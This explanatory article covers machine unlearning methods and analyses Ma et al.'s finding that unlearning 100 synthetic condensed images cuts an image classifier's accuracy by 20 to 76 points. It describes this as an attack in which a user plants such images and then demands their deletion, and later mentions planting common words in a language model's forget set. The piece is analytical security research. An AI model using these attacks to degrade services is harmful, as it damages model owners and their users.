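# Why unlearning informative data can hurt a model's accuracy more than unlearning typical data

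## What unlearning is and two ways it can cost accuracy

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and a model trained on that data can keep traces of it after the company deletes the files. Developers have since tried unlearning on mislabeled examples, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge.

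Unlearning often lowers a model's accuracy on data it wasn't asked to forget, and the size of the loss depends heavily on which examples are removed. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an image classifier unlearn a hundred specially built images, 0.2 percent of its training data. Depending on the unlearning method, the classifier ended up 20 to 76 percentage points less accurate than after unlearning a hundred ordinary images. Such a gap could mean that removing the data made the loss unavoidable, or that the unlearning method did unnecessary damage.

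### Training, and the model to aim for

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, which together go by the symbol θ. A loss function ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the network does on one example z; for an image classifier, z is an image together with its correct label. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over the training data small. It relies on the gradient, ∇ℓ, a list that holds the slope of the loss for each weight. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step goes the opposite way:

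$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and training takes many thousands of steps.

A deletion request divides the training data in two. The forget set F holds the examples to unlearn, and the retain set R holds the rest. The obvious way to comply is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the standard against which researchers judge every cheaper method. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, explain the reasoning with photographs of faces. Anyone can guess that a deleted photograph probably showed two eyes, because all the other photographs do. Unlearning only has to remove information that the remaining data could not have supplied.

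A successfully unlearned model may therefore still classify many forgotten images correctly. As Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress, the retrained model will often get them right too, simply because it generalizes from similar images. (They would prefer to call this task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behavior.)

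Training also depends on random starting weights and a random order of examples, so two retrained models will differ slightly. Careful comparisons therefore use many retrained models. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) compares the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones.

Retraining a large model for every unlearning request takes too much compute. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights, which is meant to produce a model close to the retrained one with much less compute.

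### Two ways to adjust the weights

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It takes the training step and flips the sign, so that the loss on the forget set goes up:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \tau \sum_{z \in F} \nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

Here τ is the unlearning rate, which plays the same role as η, and the sum runs over the examples in the forget set. These steps don't reverse training, because the original steps were taken at other weights, between steps for other examples, where the slopes were different from those at the finished model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) makes the same point about language models and adds that unchecked ascent can wreck a model's general usefulness. The rule also has no built-in stopping point, since the loss on the forget set can keep rising and the value it would have in the retrained model is unknown unless somebody retrains.

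The other method estimates the weights that retraining would produce and moves the model directly to them. It needs the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. The Hessian, H, is the table of the loss's second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of weights. A small move away from the best weights raises the loss sharply in a direction of high curvature, while even a large move raises it only slightly in a flat direction.

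At the end of ideal training the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, since otherwise another step would still lower the loss. The gradients of the retain set and those of the forget set must then cancel exactly. Without the forget set a slope is left over, and Newton's method removes it by treating the loss as a smooth bowl and going straight to the bottom:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - H_R^{-1}\sum_{z \in R}\nabla \ell(z,\theta) = \theta + H_R^{-1}\sum_{z \in F}\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

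H_R is the Hessian of the loss summed over the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step longer in directions where the loss is flatter. Golatkar and colleagues use the form with the retain set. The form with the forget set comes from *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019), apart from a term for regularization (a penalty on large weights). Removing one example z out of n shifts the weights by roughly (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ), where H is now the average Hessian over the training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this estimate from statistics into modern machine learning, which is why unlearning papers call the step an influence update.

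Some papers, including *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025), write the influence update with a minus sign. In Koh and Liang's derivation, the update has a minus sign when an example is given more weight and a plus sign when it is removed.

An invented example with a single weight shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the training data are the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 8, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training puts θ at the average, 5, and retraining without the 8 would put it at 4. For the influence update, the gradient of the forgotten number is 5 − 8 = −3 and the curvatures of the three retained losses add up to 3, so θ moves by −3/3 = −1 and reaches exactly 4. Gradient ascent with τ = 0.1 moves θ to 4.7, then 4.37, then 4.01, which is very close to the retrained value. But the rule has no condition for stopping there,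 and if it continues, θ reaches 3.61 on the next step and 0.22 after ten steps.

The influence update is exact here because the loss is quadratic, and Guo and colleagues show that the same holds for least-squares regression in general. A deep network's loss is not quadratic, and its Hessian, with millions of rows, is too large to invert. Extending the guarantees to deep networks "remains challenging", according to *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026).

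### How much a weight or an example matters

Since the full Hessian is out of reach, researchers often fall back on the Fisher information. For weight number i it is

$$F_i = \text{average over } (x,y) \text{ of } \left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x,\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the network assigns to label y for image x. If F_i is large, a small change in that weight alters the network's output strongly. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, treat it as a measure of the weight's importance. Near the end of training it also approximates the curvature, and it needs only first derivatives. Computing it once on the forget set and once on the retain set reveals which weights matter to which data.

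For examples, the corresponding quantity is influence. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training example i on another example j as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[\text{correct on } j \text{ after training on all data}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } j \text{ after training without } i]$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. When j is i, the result is the memorization score, which is how much more likely a model is to predict an example's given label if it trained on that example. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph labeled "chair". A network can learn that label, but no network would predict it without having trained on that photograph, so the score is close to 1. An ordinary cat photograph with the correct label scores close to 0.

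Measuring these scores by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70 percent of the data, and compared the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. The Hessian formula estimates the same kind of effect with less compute. Koh and Liang used it to analyze a simple classifier and found that an example has more influence when the model fits it badly, and when its gradient points in a flat direction, where changing the model's parameters barely raises the loss on the other training examples.

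### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Write a_o for the accuracy of the original model on fresh test images, a_r for that of the retrained model, and a_u for that of the unlearned model. The total loss then has two parts:

$$a_o - a_u = (a_o - a_r) + (a_r - a_u)$$

The part a_o − a_r is the accuracy that the deleted data contributed. Retraining without that data loses this accuracy too, so any unlearning method that matches the retrained model must also lose it. Jasiorski and colleagues observe that even perfect unlearning can reduce accuracy, because the new model has less data to learn from. This loss is often tiny for randomly chosen data. When they deleted up to 30 percent of three image datasets at random and retrained, accuracy hardly changed.

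The part a_r − a_u is overshoot. It is damage that the method adds on top, and a better method could avoid it.

The following numbers are invented. All three forget sets have the same size.

| Invented example | Typical images | Informative set A | Informative set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Retrained accuracy | 89% | 64% | 89% |
| Unlearned accuracy | 87% | 60% | 60% |
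| What the data was worth | 1 point | 26 points | 1 point |
| Overshoot | 2 points | 4 points | 29 points |

Someone who compares only the original and unlearned models can't tell sets A and B apart, because accuracy falls by 30 points in both cases. But the model's owner needs new data in case A and a less damaging unlearning algorithm in case B.

Low overshoot doesn't prove that unlearning worked. A method that leaves the weights unchanged forgets nothing, yet its overshoot is zero or less whenever the data to be forgotten helped accuracy. An evaluation should therefore also compare the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set with the retrained model's.

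Two similar terms in the field also have different meanings. Ma and colleagues use "over-unlearning" when a model is less accurate after unlearning an attacker's data than after unlearning a normal user's. That definition does not involve a retrained model, so it covers both parts of the drop. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) uses "overforgetting" when accuracy on the forget set, rather than on the test images, falls below that of the retrained model.

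### What papers mean by "informative"

Ma and colleagues use "informative data" to mean condensed images. These are a few synthetic images, optimized so that their average features match those of a large real dataset when computed by many different networks. A network trained on the condensed images should then perform about as well as one trained on the full dataset.

Other experiments use hard examples, those on which the model has low confidence or high loss. In one test, Jasiorski and colleagues picked the 25 images with the worst logits, the raw scores a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities.

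Influential examples are the ones for which removing them and retraining the model changes its predictions most. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues drew forget sets from a table of these influences. Zhao and colleagues sorted examples by memorization score, which is an example's influence on itself.

These groups can overlap, since a high loss tends to raise influence, but they can also be near opposites. Ma and colleagues describe their condensed images as lying close to the center of the data distribution. Highly memorized examples are mostly oddities and labeling errors at its edges. The cat labeled "chair" is hard and highly memorized, but training on it probably doesn't help a network classify other images. A result for one group is therefore weak evidence about another until someone tests it there.

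### Hard to erase and harmful to erase

An example is hard to erase if it is difficult to make the model treat it as the retrained model would, and harmful to erase if the attempt lowers accuracy elsewhere. Some measures combine the two, such as the score used by Zhao and colleagues. They take the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget, retain and test sets, subtract each gap from 1, and multiply the results. Suppose one method leaves accuracy on the forget set 30 points above the retrained model's but matches it on the other two sets, while another method matches it everywhere except the test set, where accuracy is 30 points lower. Both methods score 0.7, though only the second has reduced the model's accuracy outside the forget set.

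The two problems can also occur with the same data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues report that most of their gradient ascent runs either did nothing or broke the model, depending on settings such as the learning rate. Ma and colleagues found that their condensed images took more effort to erase than ordinary ones, and that erasing them did more damage. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When unlearning is free* that examples with almost no influence don't need to be unlearned.

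### Four candidate explanations

- Lost information: informative examples hold knowledge on which the model's accuracy on many other images depends, and that knowledge goes when they go.
- Large updates: informative examples have large gradients, so unlearning them moves the weights further from the values that worked.
- Important weights: unlearning informative examples changes the weights to which the model's outputs are most sensitive, which Ma and colleagues call "crucial parameters".
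- Overlap: the forget set and the retain set have so much in common, in their gradients or in the network's internal representation, that a step which raises the loss on one raises it on the other.

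## A hundred condensed images that cost a classifier 20 to 76 points

Ma and colleagues published their experiment in July 2024 as a security warning. In their scenario, a company trains a classifier on images from many users, and one user later demands that the classifier unlearn his. This is an ordinary deletion request, since the model did train on those images. Adding them to the training set did no harm, but unlearning them sharply lowers the classifier's accuracy. They argue that the images carry a great deal of knowledge, so that without them the model "inevitably largely loses its utility", but a control run in the same paper contradicts this explanation.

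The central experiment uses ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and cars. Ma's team added 100 condensed images, ten per class, and trained the network on the combined set. They then used four methods to unlearn the condensed images and, for comparison, 100 ordinary photographs.

### Images that match an average

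The condensed images come from a technique called distribution matching, which Zhao and Bilen (2021) introduced in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching* to make training cheaper. The algorithm starts from a few real photographs of a class and changes their pixels. A network with random weights turns every image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The algorithm adjusts the pixels to bring the condensed images' average features closer to those of the real images, and repeats this with thousands of new random networks. For one class, with real images T and condensed images S, the quantity to minimize is

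$$\mathbb{E}_{\vartheta}\left\|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\psi_\vartheta(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\psi_\vartheta(s)\right\|^2$$

where ψ_ϑ(x) stands for the features that a network with weights ϑ computes from image x, and the expectation runs over the random networks.

In Zhao and Bilen's tests, a small network trained on 100 condensed CIFAR-10 images classified 48.9 percent of the test images correctly. The same network reached 26.0 percent with 100 randomly chosen photographs and 84.8 percent with all 50,000.

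The formula guarantees that condensed images lie near the center of the data, as Ma and colleagues assume, only when each class has one condensed image. That image's features must then match the class average. With ten images per class, only the average of their features has to match. Suppose one feature has the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 in four real images, for an average of 3. Two condensed images with the values 3 and 3 would match that average, but so would two with the values −5 and 11, both outside the range of the real values.

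*Dataset Condensation with Latent Quantile Matching* (2024) gives an example in which a feature's largest value is higher in the condensed data than in the original data. *Exploiting Inter-sample and Inter-feature Relations in Dataset Distillation* (2024) found that the features of condensed images scatter within a class and blur the boundaries between classes, especially when there are few images per class. Zhao and Bilen's plot, with 50 images per class, shows the condensed images spread across the whole region that the real ones occupy. According to a survey, *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), newer methods match more than the mean of the distribution. But *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) found that, on three datasets drawn from the ImageNet photo collection, well-chosen real images resemble the full data more closely than synthetic ones do.

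Being close to the class average isn't enough to make a set of images informative. Zhao and Bilen also tested herding, which selects real photographs whose average features are close to the class average. Accuracy with ten herded images per class was 31.6 percent, somewhat better than with random photographs, but with 50 per class it was 40.4 percent, worse than the 43.4 percent from random photographs.

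The matching average could matter a lot for unlearning, though. In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient of the loss for the weights that belong to class k is

$$(p_k(x)-y_k)\,h(x)$$

where h(x) holds the features that enter the layer, p_k(x) is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. As Zhao and Bilen point out, the mean gradient over images of one class is therefore a weighted average of their features, in which badly classified images count more. Two sets of cat pictures with the same average features will tend to have similar mean gradients there. Gradient ascent on ten condensed cats might then push the weights in much the same direction as ascent on all 5,000 real cats.

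Dhasade, Ding and colleagues (2023) built *QuickDrop*, an unlearning method for models that several participants train jointly without sharing their data, on a similar effect. Each participant condenses its data into a synthetic set about 1 percent as large by matching gradients directly instead of features. To make the model forget a whole class, the participants run gradient ascent on the synthetic images instead of the real ones. This took 1/463 as long as retraining. Ascent also harms the classes the model should keep, so a round of repair training follows.

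*QuickDrop* is designed to forget an entire class. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the forget set represents all ten classes, so a step that erases what it represents would make the classifier worse on every class. This is a version of the overlap explanation, but it remains a conjecture here because they matched features in random networks and did not compare the gradients of condensed and real images in the trained ResNet-18.

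### Four methods with settings from ordinary images

One of the four methods is plain gradient ascent, which the paper calls "negative gradient". Two others come from Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, who wanted to correct training data as well as delete it, for example by replacing a credit card number with random digits. Their first-order update takes each original example z and a corrected version z̃ and moves the weights by

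$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\tau\left(\sum \nabla\ell(\tilde z,\theta)-\sum\nabla\ell(z,\theta)\right)$$

The update lowers the loss on the corrected examples and raises it on the originals. Without corrected examples, it becomes gradient ascent. In the version Ma's team used, z̃ is the original image plus a perturbation δ, with the same label. A slightly perturbed image has nearly the same gradient as the original, so the two terms almost cancel and the weights hardly move.

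The second-order update replaces the unlearning rate τ with the inverse Hessian, which makes it an influence update. Warnecke and colleagues prove guarantees for it only when the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point. A deep network's loss isn't strictly convex, so the guarantees don't cover it.

The fourth method, amnesiac unlearning, needs preparation during training. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, have the model's owner record which examples each batch contained and how much that batch changed every weight. To unlearn, the owner subtracts the recorded changes Δ of all batches that contained an example from the forget set:

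$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{batches with } F}\Delta_b$$

The result differs from a retrained model, as Graves and colleagues note, because each batch's update depends on the weights that earlier batches left behind. In an invented example, training should move a weight from 0 to 1, and each batch closes 60 percent of the remaining distance. A condensed batch comes first and two real batches follow, so the weight moves to 0.6, then 0.84, then 0.936. Subtracting the first update leaves the weight at 0.336. Retraining on only the two real batches would bring it to 0.84, because they would make most of the change that the condensed batch had made before them.

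In their own tests on a similar network, Graves's team found that accuracy stayed close to the original when they subtracted at most 1 percent of the batches, and fell quickly beyond that. A little further training on the remaining data restored the accuracy. Ma and colleagues ruled out such repairs, arguing that a service shouldn't go back to other users' data every time somebody files a request, so their figures show the damage before any repair.

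The choice of settings also affects the comparison. Ma's team tuned the unlearning methods on ordinary images to get the most thorough unlearning that didn't significantly reduce accuracy, then used the same settings and number of epochs (passes over the data) for the condensed images. The tuning therefore helped keep the accuracy losses from unlearning ordinary images small.

This test is realistic for a company that handles every request with one automatic procedure, but it doesn't show whether gentler settings would have erased the condensed images with less damage. That would require accuracy on the forgotten images before and after unlearning, and the paper reports accuracy only on the test set and the full training set. Tuning probably doesn't explain all of the damage, however, because the two methods that did the most damage on CIFAR-10, amnesiac unlearning and the second-order update,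 have no unlearning rate in their formulas.

### The damage

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, so its 100 condensed images came to one per class. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, condensed images | CIFAR-100, ordinary images | CIFAR-100, condensed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.52% | 89.52% | 64.38% | 64.38% |
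| Amnesiac | 86.01% | 10.25% | 47.38% | 3.17% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.39% | 69.79% | 63.41% | 41.76% |
| First-order | 89.30% | 67.36% | 63.01% | 35.62% |
| Second-order | 89.58% | 57.51% | 64.32% | 42.86% |

The gap of 20 to 76 points comes from the two CIFAR-10 columns. Amnesiac unlearning of the condensed images reduced the classifier there to chance accuracy, which is 10 percent for ten classes. In this part of the work, Ma's team kept the condensed images in separate batches. At common batch sizes, these would make up well under 1 percent of all batches, a share that Graves's team could subtract with almost no loss of accuracy.

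Unlearning ordinary images sometimes hurt accuracy too. Amnesiac unlearning of 100 ordinary images lowered accuracy by 17 points on CIFAR-100, nearly as much as gradient ascent did when unlearning the condensed images of CIFAR-10.

The same pattern appears on two simpler datasets of 60,000 images each. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed at about 99 percent when the classifier unlearned ordinary images but fell to between 44 and 76 percent when it unlearned condensed ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures, accuracy fell from 93.56 percent to between 43 and 65 percent.

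The direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. The paper's table gives one figure per cell with no measure of spread, and two of the paper's results don't match. In a comparison of network designs, gradient ascent on 100 condensed CIFAR-10 images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by more than 30 points, whichever network had produced the images. The main table reports a drop of 19.6 points for what seems to be the same setup, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

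Ma and colleagues also asked how much of the training data someone needs to build such images. They condensed random portions of CIFAR-10, always into 100 images, and repeated the unlearning. The last row repeats the main result.

| Share of CIFAR-10 condensed | Amnesiac | Gradient ascent | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.23% | 77.83% | 74.84% | 77.63% |
| 5% | 10.23% | 74.91% | 70.40% | 71.67% |
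| 10% | 10.04% | 70.79% | 68.54% | 64.33% |
| 100% | 10.25% | 69.79% | 67.36% | 57.51% |

Unlearning images built from only 2 percent of the data, or 1,000 photographs, lowered the classifier's accuracy by at least 11 points more than unlearning ordinary images did. With images built from 10 percent of the data, gradient ascent and the first-order update lowered accuracy almost as much as with images built from all of it. On CIFAR-100, the losses also grew with the share of data, from 11 to 16 points at 2 percent to 18 to 24 points at 10 percent. These ranges exclude amnesiac unlearning, which reduced accuracy to about 2 percent every time. On Fashion-MNIST, the trend was irregular.

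The trend is consistent with both the lost-information and overlap explanations. Images condensed from more data hold more information, so unlearning them could remove more. The overlap explanation also predicts the trend, because an average over 100 photographs per class is already close to the average over all 5,000, and adding more photographs brings it only slightly closer.

### What retraining would have lost

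Ma and colleagues trained models with and without the condensed images and reported comparable accuracy. They wanted to show that condensed images do no harm during training. But the model trained without them saw only the 50,000 original photographs, which are exactly the retain set for the deletion request, so it is also the retrained model. If deleting the condensed images deprived a model of knowledge, this one should have been less accurate.

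The retrained model reached 89.72 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.52 percent for the original model, which had also trained on the condensed images. The difference is too small to be meaningful, since the team's other CIFAR-10 models scored up to 90.2 percent before unlearning. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model reached 64.11 percent and the original 64.38 percent. The condensed images contributed almost nothing to accuracy on either dataset.

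Almost all of the drop is therefore overshoot. On CIFAR-10, the overshoot is 19.9 points for gradient ascent, 22.4 for the first-order update, 32.2 for the second-order update and 79.5 for amnesiac unlearning. The second-order update explicitly estimates the weights that retraining would produce. An accurate estimate would have given an accuracy near 89.7 percent, but this one gave 57.5 percent.

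The classifier's accuracy on its training images supports the same reading. It fell from 97.13 percent to 61.19 percent after second-order unlearning of the condensed images. Nearly all of the training images belong to the retain set, which was not meant to be unlearned, and the retrained model classified 97.08 percent of them correctly.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the unlearning several times, as a cautious company might to make sure the data is gone. Repetition typically lowered accuracy by less than 10 points with ordinary images and by more than 40 with condensed ones. The retrained model's accuracy can't depend on how many times the company runs its unlearning procedure, so any damage the extra rounds add is overshoot by definition.

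The result isn't surprising in hindsight, because an algorithm computed the condensed images from the real photographs. Anything a network can learn about cats from the condensed images is already in the cat photographs. The condensed images each hold a lot of information, but hardly any that the retain set lacks.

### Which explanations the team measured

The evidence for the information hypothesis comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained networks on either the condensed images alone or an equal number of ordinary images. The condensed images gave higher accuracy with all four network designs they tried. This confirms Zhao and Bilen's result, but it only measures how useful the images are to a network trained on nothing else. The control run indicates that their value is about zero to a network that also trains on 50,000 photographs.

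A further experiment simulated an outsider who cannot access the training data and must condense images from another dataset. The target model was trained on MNIST-M, a set of MNIST digits blended into colorful photographs, and the condensed images came from plain MNIST. Gradient ascent on 200 of them left accuracy at 74.86 percent, compared with 98.54 percent for ordinary images. A model trained without any condensed images scored 98.61 percent, so this loss also came from overshoot.

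This result fits poorly with the idea that condensed images do damage because they lie at the center of the data. Plain digits on a black background are unusual in MNIST-M, even if a trained network represents them similarly to the other images. The team also found that leaving the condensed images out of training raised the loss on those images far more than leaving out ordinary images raised theirs. They took this as a sign that the condensed images carry more information, but it also means that the rest of the data did not prepare the model well for them, as is the case with highly memorized examples. The plain digits may therefore do their damage for a different reason than images condensed from the training data itself.

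A similar test with Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 200 classes, gave less clear results. The team used only the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, and made the condensed images from CIFAR-10. With the three methods other than amnesiac unlearning, accuracy was 5 to 11 points lower after unlearning these images than after unlearning ordinary ones. The original model scored 77.67 percent in one run and 74.33 percent in another, while the model without condensed images scored 74 percent. All the accuracies are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a test set of only about 300 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

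The paper calls its second measurement the budget. Ma and colleagues trained a model without the images in question and recorded its loss on them. They then took a model trained on the images and looked for the perturbation δ that would give it the same loss. The budget is the total size of these perturbations, and it was considerably larger for condensed images than for ordinary ones.

The budget counts changes to pixels, so it indicates how hard an image is to erase but doesn't directly measure harm to other images. A larger budget might still mean more harm under the first-order update, because the update's two terms cancel less when the perturbation is larger. For models with a convex loss, Warnecke and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gradient that remains after unlearning, which would be zero in the retrained model. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation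 for the first-order update and with its square for the second-order update, so a larger budget allows larger errors. But the proof doesn't cover deep networks, and Ma's team did not report how far either kind of update moved the weights.

They had the data for one such measurement, because for amnesiac unlearning they recorded every weight change from the condensed and the ordinary batches over 50 epochs. Comparing the total lengths of the two sets of changes would have directly tested the large-update explanation, but the paper shows attention maps instead. These heat maps, made with a technique called Grad-CAM, highlight the parts of an image on which a network's prediction depends most. As the team removed more of the condensed images' updates, the highlighted area drifted away from the object and spread out. Any network losing its ability to recognize objects might produce such maps,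 whatever the cause, so they don't help to choose between the explanations.

The idea about important weights is a conjecture. The team writes, in a single sentence, that it believes gradient ascent on condensed images affects "more crucial parameters in the model". The paper reports no gradient norms or estimates of weight importance, such as the Fisher information.

### Models trained on one image per class

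In an appendix, Ma and colleagues describe what they call an extreme case. They trained one network on only one ordinary image per class and another on only one condensed image per class, then made each unlearn everything it had learned. With the second-order update on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the network trained on ordinary images and by 26.8 points for the one trained on condensed images. They conclude that unlearning condensed images does more harm.

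The networks with condensed images lost more accuracy because they started with more. The network with ordinary images fell from 12.8 to 0.8 percent, and the network with condensed images fell from 28.1 to 1.3 percent. Both kinds of image led to nearly total failure, with every network ending between 0.2 and 6.2 percent across the three datasets with ten classes and all four methods.

All of these final accuracies are below the 10 percent that guessing would achieve. A network can only score that low by systematically avoiding the right answer, as it might when an update lowers the probability of the correct label. Here the retain set is empty, so the retrained model is an untrained network that guesses. For the condensed images, retraining would also lose 18.1 of the 26.8 points, and the other 8.7 are overshoot, the drop below guessing. For the ordinary images, retraining would lose 2.8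 points and the overshoot is 9.2.

So the condensed images held more knowledge in this case, and the network lost it because no other data supplied it. The overshoot was about the same for both kinds of image. In the main experiment, by contrast, retraining would have lost nothing, and the overshoot differed enormously between the two kinds.

The amnesiac results in this test are hard to understand. Every batch contained images to be forgotten, so subtracting all the recorded updates should restore the untrained network exactly, with an accuracy of about 10 percent. But the reported drops imply an accuracy of 0.8 percent on CIFAR-10 for both kinds of image. Either the procedure differed from the formula or the numbers contain an error, which is also a reason for caution about the amnesiac figures in the main table.

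### Related work since 2024

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the experiment. An obvious one would repeat the CIFAR-10 runs with several random seeds, tune each method separately for the condensed images, and record the length of each update and its alignment with the gradient of the retain set.

Two later papers study related attacks. *Data Duplication* (2025) considers an adversary who adds copies of existing training examples to the training set. The copies are fully redundant, because a model retrained without them still has the originals. In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, Ren and colleagues (2025) increased the share of common, harmless words in the text that language models were asked to forget. The models then behaved as if they had to forget whenever a normal user's prompt contained those words. Models learn common words from many other sources, so lost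 information is an unlikely cause here too. Ren and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a term to the unlearning objective that confines the forgetting to its intended target.

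## What one unlearning step does to the rest of the data: a worked calculation

How much an update harms the retain set depends on the update's length and on how sensitive the model is to changes in the update's direction. Ma and colleagues measured neither. The short calculation here shows how the two combine, using textbook calculus and invented numbers, and is not a finding of any unlearning paper.

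### One step of gradient ascent

Let L_R be the average loss over the n_R examples in the retain set, and g_R its gradient. Let g be the average gradient of the n_F examples in the forget set. One step of gradient ascent moves the weights by d = ηg. (Here η multiplies an average gradient, so it corresponds to τ times n_F in the earlier rule, which adds the gradients up.) For a small step, the retain loss changes by about

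$$\Delta L_R \approx g_R\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd$$

where H is the Hessian of L_R. The first term is what the change would be if the slope stayed the same all along the step. The second corrects for the curvature.

At the end of ideal training, with no penalty on large weights, the gradients of the two sets cancel, so g_R = −(n_F/n_R)g. The two average gradients point in exactly opposite directions, however similar the two sets of examples may be. Writing r for n_F/n_R, the change becomes

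$$\Delta L_R \approx -\eta\, r\,\|g\|^2+\tfrac12\,\eta^2\kappa\,\|g\|^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{g^{\top}Hg}{\|g\|^2}$$

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and κ is the curvature of the retain loss along it.

The first term is negative, so a very small ascent step improves the model on the retain set. During training, the forget set pulled the weights away from the values that are best for the retain set, and the step moves them part of the way back. All the harm comes from the curvature term. Along this line, the retain loss is lowest at η = r/κ, and once η passes 2r/κ it is higher than before unlearning.

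The earlier example with the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 8 has r = 1/3 and κ = 1. A step size of 1/3 moves θ from 5 to 4, the retrained value. A step size of 2/3 moves θ from 5 to 3, where the loss on the three retained numbers is the same as at 5. Any larger step size makes that loss higher than it was at 5.

The threshold 2r/κ doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, which affects how much damage a step does but not whether it does any. The threshold does depend on the size of the forget set. When that set is small, the threshold is very low, so even a small step can exceed it.

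### Length and direction

Suppose the forget set is 0.2 percent the size of the retain set (for example, 100 images and 50,000 images), and the step size is 0.01.

| Gradient length | Curvature along the gradient | First term | Curvature term | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.00002 | +0.0005 | +0.00048 |
| 50 | 10 | −0.05 | +1.25 | +1.20 |
| 50 | 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.0125 | −0.0375 |

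The first two rows are both past the threshold, which is 0.0004 at a curvature of 10. The damage in the first row is too small to notice. In the second, the gradient is 50 times as long and the damage is 2,500 times as large. A rise of 1.20 in cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) means that this probability typically falls to 30 percent of its former value. The third row has the same long gradient but in a flat direction, where the threshold is 0.04, and the retain loss goes down.

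Neither the size of the update nor the curvature is therefore enough on its own to predict the damage. Two recent papers use the same expansion to set an upper limit on the harm. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026), the limit is the first term plus half the largest curvature times the squared length of the step. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a limit that grows with the distance between the old and new weights. Both limits are calculated for the worst direction, so a long update can do much less harm than the limit.

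The calculation also suggests why random forget sets do so little damage. The average gradient over all the training data is zero, and a random sample's average will be close to zero because the individual gradients mostly cancel. The remaining sampling noise shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples in the sample. Hard examples have longer gradients, and if several of them pull the weights in the same direction, their gradients add up instead of canceling.

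At an exact minimum, overlap between the forget set and the retain set can't make the first term positive, because the two sets' average gradients always point in opposite directions. But overlap can raise the curvature κ. Near the end of training, the Fisher information approximates H, so κ is roughly the average squared component of individual retain-set gradients along g. If many retained examples have gradients with sizable components along g, some positive and some negative, the average of those components may be tiny while κ is large.

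### Where the formula breaks down

The expansion treats the curvature as constant over the step. That is reasonable for a step of length 0.01, as in the first row of the table, but doubtful for one of length 0.5, as in the other two rows. The figure of 1.20 therefore indicates serious damage but is not a precise forecast.

The formula also describes loss on training data rather than accuracy on test images. If the probability of the correct label falls from 97 to 60 percent, the loss rises by 0.48 but the prediction stays correct.

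Real training usually stops before the gradients cancel exactly, and then the first term can have either sign. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, estimated the dot product of the two gradients while unlearning question-and-answer data from a language model with seven billion weights. It averaged 0.0004 in one setting and 0.0006 in another. Since both averages are positive, ascent on the forget set would raise the retain loss even without any effect from curvature. However, the averages come from small batches and may include steps taken after the model's weights had already changed.

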